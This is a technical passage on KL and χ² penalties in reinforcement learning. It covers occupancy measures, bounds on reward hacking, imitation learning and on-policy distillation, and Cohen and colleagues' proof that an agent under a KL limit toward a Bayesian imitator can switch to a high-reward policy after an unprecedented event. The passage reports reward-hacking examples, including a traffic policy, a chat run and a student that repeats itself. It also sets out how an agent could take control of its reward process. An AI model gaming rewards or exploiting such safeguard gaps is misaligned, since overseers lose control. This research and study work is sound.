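The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) captures the change directly. It is the discounted state distribution ρ_π introduced earlier, extended to pairs of states and actions and rescaled to sum to one. A policy's average reward is the mean of the reward under this distribution. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures has two parts:

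KL(μ_π‖μ_ref) = KL between the state distributions + average KL between the action distributions

An action penalty includes only the last term. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, that term is 0.0013 nats and the state term is 0.057 nats, more than forty times as large.

### Correlated proxies and a bound on the true reward

A proof that a penalty prevents reward hacking needs a definition of a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may disagree completely elsewhere. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed parks a car on a motorway slip road, which keeps the motorway fast and leaves everyone behind the parked car stuck.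 Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy.

A learned reward model also qualifies if it is accurate on the reference policy's data. If its mean squared error on that data is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, r is at least 1 − ε.

Their main theorem uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures:

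χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref) = E_{μ_π}[μ_π(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1]

Let G be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r)·[ G̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref)) ]

The gain G̃ can be measured during training. The square root is the most that errors in the proxy could have contributed to that gain. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't explain, and χ² measures how far the policy has moved into states and actions where that unexplained part could be large. Subtracting the square root from G̃ and dividing by r converts the remaining gain into units of true reward.

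Suppose r = 0.8 and the policy has raised the proxy by two standard deviations. If χ² is 6.25, errors can account for at most 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 of those standard deviations, so the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.5)/0.8 = 0.625 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the mean of any quantity differs between μ_ref and μ_π by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the quantity's variance under μ_ref. Applying this bound to the unexplained part of the proxy gives the square root in the theorem.

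The same inequality limits G̃ to √χ², so the lower bound is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². This maximum shrinks as the proxy gets worse and r falls, despite the factor 1/r.

The theorem requires that the policy never do anything that has zero probability under the reference policy. A designer must estimate r, which depends on the unknown true reward. In some environments no policy can raise the lower bound above zero, even though better policies exist. The bound covers only the average true reward, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its frequency and the loss the true reward assigns to it.

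### Why χ² penalises large ratios more strongly

Let w be the ratio μ_π/μ_ref for a given state and action. The KL divergence is the mean of log w over the new policy's behaviour, and the χ² divergence is the mean of w − 1. When w is 1,000, log w is about 6.9 and w − 1 is 999. If an event's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and all other events keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats and the χ² divergence is about 100.

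This difference matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Commenting briefly on an earlier version of Laidlaw and colleagues' work, Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to occupancy measures, because their construction works for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, whether the rewards are for answers or states. Applying the KL penalty to occupancies instead of actions therefore deals with accumulating changes but not with extreme errors.

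A χ² penalty blocks the construction if the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference policy, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then forces the gain in proxy reward to zero as the χ² divergence goes to zero. In the power-law column of the earlier table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats, while the χ² divergence rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, a χ² penalty is not guaranteed to block the construction.

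The stronger penalty also makes it harder to learn useful behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats and a χ² divergence of at least 999.

### Estimating and testing occupancy penalties

Action probabilities come straight from the policy, but nobody can write down how often it will visit each state of a complicated environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In each round they:

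1. run both policies and collect the states and actions they visit;
2. train the discriminator d̂(s, a) to give high values to pairs from the new policy and low values to pairs from the reference policy;
3. estimate χ² as the average of exp(d̂) − 1 over the new policy's pairs;
4. subtract (λ/√χ²)·exp(d̂) from the proxy reward, up to a constant, and update the policy with PPO.

With a standard logistic loss, the ideal discriminator outputs log(μ_π/μ_ref), so exp(d̂) is the ratio. In the glucose simulator, the discriminator's output closely matched the true log ratio. The theorem suggests setting λ to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

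Training was otherwise unstable, so the researchers capped the discriminator's effect on the reward and dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Both steps weaken the penalty on the rare, very large ratios that matter most for the worst-case divergence. The discriminator also learns only from visited states, so its estimates are unreliable for states that neither policy reached.

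They tested the method in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown rules, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is always better.

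| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
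| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. The action KL penalty prevented most of that damage, and in traffic it clearly beat the reference policy, scoring −1.33 against −2.28. For glucose, none of the 14 strengths of action KL penalty beat the reference policy, but both occupancy penalties did. The small difference between those two suggests that measuring states mattered much more there than replacing KL with χ². In the grid world, the choice of divergence also made a large difference.

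These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. A developer who knew only the proxy could easily choose a bad one. For glucose, three of the seven strengths of the state-action occupancy χ² penalty did better than the reference policy, and the weakest gave −164.0.

### Single-turn chat and agents

The table has no separate occupancy results for chat because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the whole answer counts as one action, so both policies face the same distribution of states. The prompt's frequency therefore cancels in the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, leaving π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL version of this result also holds when each token counts as an action, if the action divergences are summed over the answer. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial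 answer, so the occupancy measure contains no information beyond the token probabilities.

The choice between KL and χ² still matters for chat. The χ² penalty produced a slightly higher median reward and more consistent runs. When GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's answers with the reference policy's, the five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one had hacked the reward. Audrey Huang and colleagues had also proposed a χ² penalty in 2024, in χ² preference optimisation, a method similar to direct preference optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical.

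They expect occupancy and action penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but this depends on how the developer defines a state. If the state is the full transcript, the probabilities of the tools' responses cancel, and the KL divergence between occupancy measures is a discounted sum of the action divergences. The penalties differ when many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as the files on a computer or a patient's glucose level. An occupancy penalty on those states can discourage a harmful drift in the outcome while letting the agent word its messages differently.

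## Staying close to an expert known only from demonstrations

A KL penalty needs a reference policy that gives the probability of any action in any state. A human expert can't supply those probabilities, and developers often have only a record of what the expert did, such as a log of a driver's steering or a file of contractors' written answers. They can train a policy to imitate the record, or use reinforcement learning with that imitating policy as the reference and penalise departures from it. Either way, the record covers only the states the expert reached, and the learner will reach others.

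### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions, which reduces KL(π_expert‖π), averaged over the states the expert visited. The KL penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π‖π_expert), averaged over the learner's states. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, point out that demonstrations alone are not enough to calculate this quantity. It depends on the expert's probability for each action the learner chooses, and the demonstrations contain only the actions the expert chose.

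Suppose the demonstrations come from a good driver who always keeps the car in the middle of the lane. The cloned policy learns to steer from the middle. A small steering error then takes the car towards the edge, where there are no demonstrations and the network's output is unreliable. Another error there takes the car further out. So the cloned policy's states differ from the expert's even if the road, the car and the weather stay the same.

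Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, bound the size of this shift. Over an episode of T steps,

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_expert) ≤ (1/T) · Σₜ (T − t) · E_{s∼ρ_π,t} [ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_expert(·|s)) ]

Here ρ_π and ρ_expert are the state distributions of the learner and the expert, t runs from 0 to T − 1, and ρ_π,t is the learner's state distribution at step t. The weight T − t is the number of steps left, so an early divergence matters most. But every term on the right uses the learner's states and the opposite direction of KL from the one cloning minimises. If the learner ever takes an action the expert never takes, the right side is infinite, however small the cloning loss.

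### How mistakes compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the episode length. To derive the bound, suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the episode's T steps.

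Until its first mistake, the imitator goes through the same states as the expert would. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that the imitator could be anywhere, and the worst it can do is pay the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all. So

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ·(T − t + 1) ≤ T·Σₜ εₜ = T²·ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

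Suppose an episode has 100 steps and an imitator errs 1% of the time in states the expert would reach. If it always returns to the expert's path at the next step, it makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step on average. If it never recovers, step t is bad if the imitator has made a mistake at or before t, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives an average of about 37 bad steps.

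| Steps in the episode | Bad steps if the policy recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Without recovery, lengthening an episode from 10 to 20 steps almost quadruples the number of bad steps. In long episodes the growth slows, because nearly every step is already bad.

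The cloning loss is −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats per step, whether or not the policy recovers from mistakes. A developer who looks only at this loss can't tell whether to expect one bad step or 37. That number depends on how the policy behaves after a mistake, which the demonstrations don't show because they contain no mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for an intermediate case, taken from an earlier example in sequence prediction. The formula corresponds to a process in which a second mistake undoes the first. It gives about 29 wrong predictions over 100 steps at a 1% error rate.

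### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to collect the missing data. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy acts, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
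4. The algorithm adds the labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In the driving example, the first policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert labels those views with "steer back", and the next policy learns to recover.

The benefit depends on how much harm a single wrong action does. Let u be the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the policy itself visits, its extra cost is at most u·T·ε.

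The proof starts with an episode that the expert controls throughout, then gives the learner control of the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to all T. Each change replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the learner's, in a state that the learner reached. If the two actions differ, the cost rises by at most u. Adding up the T changes bounds the total extra cost by u·T·ε. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, that bound is 1, the cost of one bad step.

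If nobody can undo a mistake, u can be as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. An expert's labels can teach a policy to steer back from the edge of the road, but they can't help it recover from a fatal crash.

DAgger's guarantee also requires the policy class to include a policy that imitates the expert well in the new states. The theorem compares the learned policy with the best single policy for all the states collected over the rounds, so if that best policy makes many errors, the learned policy may too. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to u·T.

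The method is expensive when the expert is a person, and it can be dangerous because the learner has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some of the steps during data collection. But Belkhale and colleagues note that random switches of control feel unnatural to people and make their demonstrations noisier. They cite an alternative that adds noise to the expert's controls during recording. The expert then has to correct small deviations, so the demonstrations include recoveries.

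### On-policy distillation

If the expert is another language model, it can label millions of states cheaply. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then reduces

E_{y∼π} [ Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_teacher(·|sₜ)) ]

This is the reverse KL, averaged over the student's states. It has the same form as the KL penalty, with the teacher as the reference policy and no task reward. One example is GLM-5's final training stage, which recovers skills from earlier checkpoints.

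Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites DAgger as an inspiration. Both methods train the learner with guidance on states it reached itself. But a teacher model provides a probability for every possible token, so developers can calculate the direction of KL that they can't calculate from human demonstrations. The teacher also gives feedback on each token, while reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of Qwen3 got better results with on-policy distillation than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model.

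The compounding argument suggests that students should learn better from their own answers than from the teacher's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) tested this by varying the source of the answers and the direction of the KL divergence separately. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They then distilled each into a 1-billion-parameter student, using two learning rates and three random seeds.

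The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of KL mattered more than whose answers were used. Accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every setting with KL(teacher‖student), but ranged from 35% to 72% with KL(student‖teacher).

The gradients help explain the difference. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one half and the student gives it one in a million. Under KL(teacher‖student), the gradient for the token's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, is about −0.5, which strongly pushes the logit up. Under KL(student‖teacher), the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability, so it is only about −0.00001, and training does little to restore tokens that the student has already dropped. If the student often produces a token that has almost no probability under the teacher, the log ratio can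 be very large and the updates unstable.

Training students on their own answers did help when they had learned arithmetic puzzles with three numbers and then tried harder ones with four. Accuracy was 10–15% higher for both directions of KL, but the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

These answers were short (the teachers' averaged between 94 and 135 tokens), so mistakes had little time to compound. In another experiment, on mathematics problems with answers of about 622 tokens, training on the student's own answers with KL(student‖teacher) gave the best accuracy. The compounding argument predicts this result, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once.

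Their results also complicate the explanation by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues that a model forgets less when it learns from its own samples. Regardless of who wrote the answers they trained on, students' average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. This doesn't refute the explanation, because distillation differs from reinforcement learning in other ways, but it shows that the learning rate can matter much more than the source of the data.

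A teacher's guidance can also get worse in the student's states. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin answers to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. It stayed much more confident when it continued its own text. The student's text had put the teacher in states unlike those in the teacher's training, where it was no longer a reliable expert.

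When the teacher's probabilities are nearly equal, the student can't learn from them which token to prefer. Liu and colleagues therefore added a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident about the next one. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this raised the average score on six mathematics and programming benchmarks from 45.8% to 48.4%. With the reward's weight set ten times higher than in the main experiments, accuracy fell because the student learned to repeat itself, which makes the teacher confident about the next token but doesn't solve the problem.

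Distillation also can't easily supply facts that the student lacks. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) compares teachers with a new skill and teachers with new facts in a synthetic task. The students' exact-match rate was more than 95% for the skill, but no more than about 30% for the facts. For the facts, the reverse KL levelled off above zero. The remaining divergence was concentrated at tokens that depended on a missing fact, where the teacher was confident and the student spread its probability over several candidates.

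### What newer theory changes

The T²ε bound starts from a given error rate per step, but developers usually want to know how many demonstrations they need and whether longer tasks need more. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the older analysis was too pessimistic about this.

They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded actions. Since the log-probability of a trajectory includes the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, minimising the loss fits the distribution over whole trajectories. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, and the learner chooses from a finite class Π that includes the expert's policy. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

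8·R·log(2|Π|/δ) / n

As a fraction of R, the bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the episode's length. With 12 million candidate policies, 1,600 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most about 10% of R.

The proof uses the probability that two policies disagree at least once in an episode. We run one policy and, at each state, also draw an action from the other. An episode with no disagreement is equally likely whichever policy we run, because both chose the same actions throughout. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same on the expert's trajectories as on the imitator's, so a bound on it under one state distribution holds unchanged under the other.

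In the 100-step example this probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if every episode with a disagreement earned no reward, the policy would lose at most 63% of the maximum reward. The older analysis bounds the error rate per step and multiplies by T to bound the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, which removes a factor of T. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall grows as T instead of T².

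They also prove that an interactive expert can't improve on this guarantee for every class of policies, but DAgger can still do much better in particular cases. In one example, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the correction at the second step is simple. A cloned policy needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

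The result assumes that the policy shares parameters across steps, as language models do. If the expert acts randomly and every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed to come within a fixed number of points of the expert can grow with T². If no policy in the class matches the expert, the remaining error per step can also produce a performance gap that grows with T². In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't noticeably widen the gap to the expert. They did widen it on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

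For safety, the proof's main limitation is that it counts every episode with a disagreement as a total loss, so it places no limit on what the policy does after a disagreement. The guarantee covers average reward in the same environment as the demonstrations, and a policy can meet it while behaving arbitrarily in unfamiliar states.

Imitation is harder for robots because their actions are continuous. A cloned policy's motor torque will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so the two policies disagree with probability 1, and if both are deterministic, the KL divergence between them is infinite. How far the robot strays from the expert's behavior depends on whether small differences in the actions shrink or grow. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, an error of 0.001 reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

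*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such growth can happen even in a system that returns to rest by itself. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well risks errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode. A policy that does nothing would be stable in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

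The theorem does not rule out every solution. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions before it observes the state again, which robotics researchers call action chunking. It can also be random in a way that depends on the state, as the popular diffusion policies are. Ordinary cloning works too if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies changes to how the robot executes actions and how researchers collect the data, since a different training loss can't remove the problem.

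### Penalising divergence from a cloned expert

Cloning alone seldom produces a good robot controller from a few dozen demonstrations. Developers therefore often clone the expert first, then improve the policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the clone, which serves as the reference policy. The clone assigns a probability to every action in every state, but these probabilities are reliable only near the demonstrations.

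Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that such a reference can be most confident in states unlike those in the demonstrations. They cloned experts with neural networks that output the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero elsewhere. Maximum-likelihood training fits the variance only at demonstrated states, so nothing in the loss keeps it from shrinking elsewhere.

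The effect on the penalty follows from the formula for the KL divergence between two normal distributions. If the learner has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has μ₀ and σ₀,

KL(π‖π_ref) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the means are 0.5 apart and the learner's standard deviation is 0.1. At a reference variance of 0.01, the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm is zero and the divergence is (0.01 + 0.25)/0.02 − 0.5 = 12.5 nats. At a variance of 0.001 it is −1.15 + 130 − 0.5, or about 128 nats. The penalty's pull on the learner's mean action is β times (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², which grows just as quickly:

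| Reference variance | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | Pull on the mean, per unit of β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

The first row has the smallest divergence that any reference variance could give here. The learner's behaviour is the same in all four rows, so a divergence of 128 nats from a clone is weak evidence that the learner is far from the expert. The clone may just be overconfident. A few such states can also dominate the average divergence. If they make up 1% of the states the learner visits, they add 1.28 nats to the average.

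The penalty then pulls the learner hard towards a mean action that is only a guess. Rudner and colleagues tested the effect of the variance alone on simulated walking and running tasks. They used a reference whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or collapsed. At still smaller values, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

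To fix this, they replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action from a state's similarity to the demonstrated states. Its variance is small close to the demonstrations, so the penalty keeps the learner near the expert there, and it weakens as the variance rises further away.

An ablation on the door-opening task shows how much the variance matters. The simulated hand has 28 degrees of freedom, the researchers had 25 demonstrations, and the learner received a reward only for opening the door. They gave every reference the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and changed only the variance. With badly calibrated variances from neural networks, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time, far less often than the mean actions the penalty pulled them towards, and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process's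 variance, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

Simpler fixes didn't work. The neural-network references in this test already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which prevents the most extreme penalties but doesn't make the reference less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. Averaging several networks, or randomly switching off parts of a network to estimate its uncertainty, didn't correct the calibration either. The Gaussian process takes more computation, and with 15,000 data points from a running task, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

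Papadopoulos and Vouros use no cloned reference. Their algorithm maximises the task reward while keeping KL(π_expert‖π), estimated on the demonstrations, near or below a chosen limit. An overconfident clone can't distort this constraint, but the constraint doesn't directly restrict the policy in states the expert never visited. The Gaussian process also leaves the learner freer in such states. This freedom lets a robot learn to recover when its hand slips off the door handle, but it weakens the penalty as a safeguard against actions the expert would have avoided.

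## When the reference is a learned imitation of a trusted policy

A well-calibrated imitation of a trusted expert is uncertain in unfamiliar states, so a KL penalty toward it restrains the learner less there. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, this lets a reinforcement learner pursue almost any simple goal, including ones the expert would never pursue, while the total divergence stays below a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. The learner exploits the imitator's justified uncertainty, rather than the overconfidence that Rudner and colleagues found in cloned experts.

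In a paper presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that never resets, so its actions and observations form one long sequence. Trusted people choose the first k actions, an imitator learns from those actions, and then the agent takes over and maximises a reward under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator. "Trusted" here means only that the people avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear.

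### The maximum over observations

Let o be the whole sequence of observations and a the whole sequence of actions from the moment the agent takes over. Write π(a|o) for the product of the policy's probabilities for each action, given everything before it. The constraint limits

KL_max(π‖π_ref) = max_o Σ_a π(a|o) · log [π(a|o) / π_ref(a|o)]

Suppose an observer watches the agent and tries to work out whether π or π_ref is choosing the actions. If π is choosing them, the sum is the average amount of evidence the observer collects for π. The maximum is the value of that sum for the observations that would reveal the most.

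KL_max is a worst case over the environment but an average over the agent's own choices. In the earlier example, the policy differs from its reference by 20 nats in one state, which makes up one in 10,000 of the states in training. If observations alone can lead to that state, KL_max is at least 20 nats, while the average divergence is 0.002. But if the agent reaches the state only after an action that it takes once in a thousand times, the state adds only 0.02 nats to KL_max.

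The formula also fixes the observations in advance, so it can understate the divergence in an environment that reacts to the agent. Suppose the agent's first action is A or B with equal probability. It then diverges from the reference by 4 nats if observation x follows A or observation y follows B, and does not diverge otherwise. The average divergence is 2 nats if the observation is always x or always y, but 4 nats if the environment returns x after A and y after B.

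KL_max is still a much stronger constraint than the usual penalty, because it covers observations that never occurred in training. If the reference were the trusted policy itself, KL_max would limit how far the agent could depart from that policy under any fixed sequence of observations.

### No triangle inequality

Two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third and still have an infinite divergence from each other, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality as ordinary distances do. The earlier expert always answers "No", and its imitator answers "Yes" once in a hundred times. If the imitator is the reference and the new policy π is identical to it, KL(π‖π_ref) is zero and KL(π_trusted‖π_ref) is about 0.01 nats, but KL(π‖π_trusted) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that KL(π‖π_trusted) can be infinite however small the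 other two divergences are.

The gap matters even when it is finite. Suppose the trusted person would answer "Yes" once in a billion times, and the reference would do so once in a hundred. A policy that always answers "Yes" then has a KL divergence of ln 10⁹ ≈ 20.7 nats from the person but only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the reference.

### A Bayesian imitator and a simple goal

The triangle example shows that such a gap is possible. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that a very careful imitator always has one.

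A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of candidate models of the trusted person and gives each a prior weight. After each action the person takes, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, a 1960s formalization of Occam's razor. The candidates are all the programs that output predictions, and a program n bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x.

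Suppose that an event E happens for the first time. Let U be a utility function that scores the agent's whole history between 0 and 1, and let v be any value below the best expected score achievable from this point. Theorem 1 states that some policy has an expected score above v and a total divergence from ξ, for the rest of the agent's life, of less than Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) + d

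One bit is 0.69 nats. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 where the proof multiplies, so the proof gives a tighter limit in nats.) The proof has six steps:

1. Search for a policy π* whose expected score is above v.
2. Take any candidate program ν and write a new program ν′, which copies ν until E has happened and then acts as π* would.
3. The new program is at most Δ bits longer than ν, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large.
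4. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so no demonstration can change the ratio of their weights.
5. Every candidate has a modified version like this, so when E happens the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. They all now predict what π* would do, so ξ gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*.

The log ratio of π* to ξ is therefore at most Δ·ln 2 nats for every sequence of actions and observations, however long. So a constraint that also took the maximum over the agent's own actions would not exclude π* either.

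The first two terms of Δ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the goal and of the event. "Add up the rewards" is a very short description of a goal. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The third term covers the search's target score, which must be multiplied by ξ's probability for the history so far because the search can compute a policy's expected score only in that form. We can choose v to make this product a round number, such as a power of two. If the history has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), specifying a power of two within a factor of two of the optimum takes little more than 20 bits, and getting closer takes more.

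Cohen and colleagues describe d as small but don't calculate it, and it depends on the programming language. Even a fairly large Δ matters little over a long life, because the agent incurs it only once. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the limit is 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. With β = 0.05 per nat, the total penalty for switching to π* is at most 35 points of reward. If the new behaviour earns 0.01 points more per step, the agent recovers that in about 3,500 steps.

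The agent can also imitate ξ exactly, which uses none of its KL budget, until a suitable event occurs. It can then use the whole budget to switch to a different policy.

The theorem is about high reward, and connecting high reward with harm requires further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world, receives its reward as part of its observations, and could secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the process that delivers it. If the agent is capable enough to recognise this, a near-optimal policy would be disastrous, and Theorem 1 shows that a KL limit rules out such a policy only if the limit is below the KL divergence incurred by switching to it. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

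### Why more demonstrations barely help

Step 4 of the proof holds however long the record of trusted behaviour is, because ν and ν′ agree on all of it. A longer record therefore can't be relied on to make the imitator more certain and allow a looser limit. More data raises Δ mainly by using up simple events. Once an event has happened, it is no longer unprecedented, and the agent has to wait for one with a longer description.

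Simple new events run out extremely slowly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses only events of the form "It is now step T", which first occur at step T and take about as many bits to describe as the number T. Some very large numbers have short descriptions. For example, a program can specify step 2ⁿ using only n, which takes about log₂ n bits. After about a million steps (2²⁰), n is around 20. After a trillion steps (2⁴⁰), n is around 40, so squaring the amount of data adds only about one bit, or roughly 0.7 nats, to the description length of this kind of switch.

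The third term of Δ can also grow with the history, but only by about one bit each time the history doubles in length. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to one faced by self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would make matters worse. Moving 1% of the probability to a new action adds the same amount to this distance whether the reference takes that action often or never, so the best way to raise the score within a given limit is always to move probability to the highest-scoring action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected utility, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. By contrast, a finite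 KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

### The silent teacher

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar failure in a language model. In their experiment, an agent and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, with the agent writing the teacher's lines and Mixtral writing the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. The reference policy was the same Mixtral model writing the teacher's lines.

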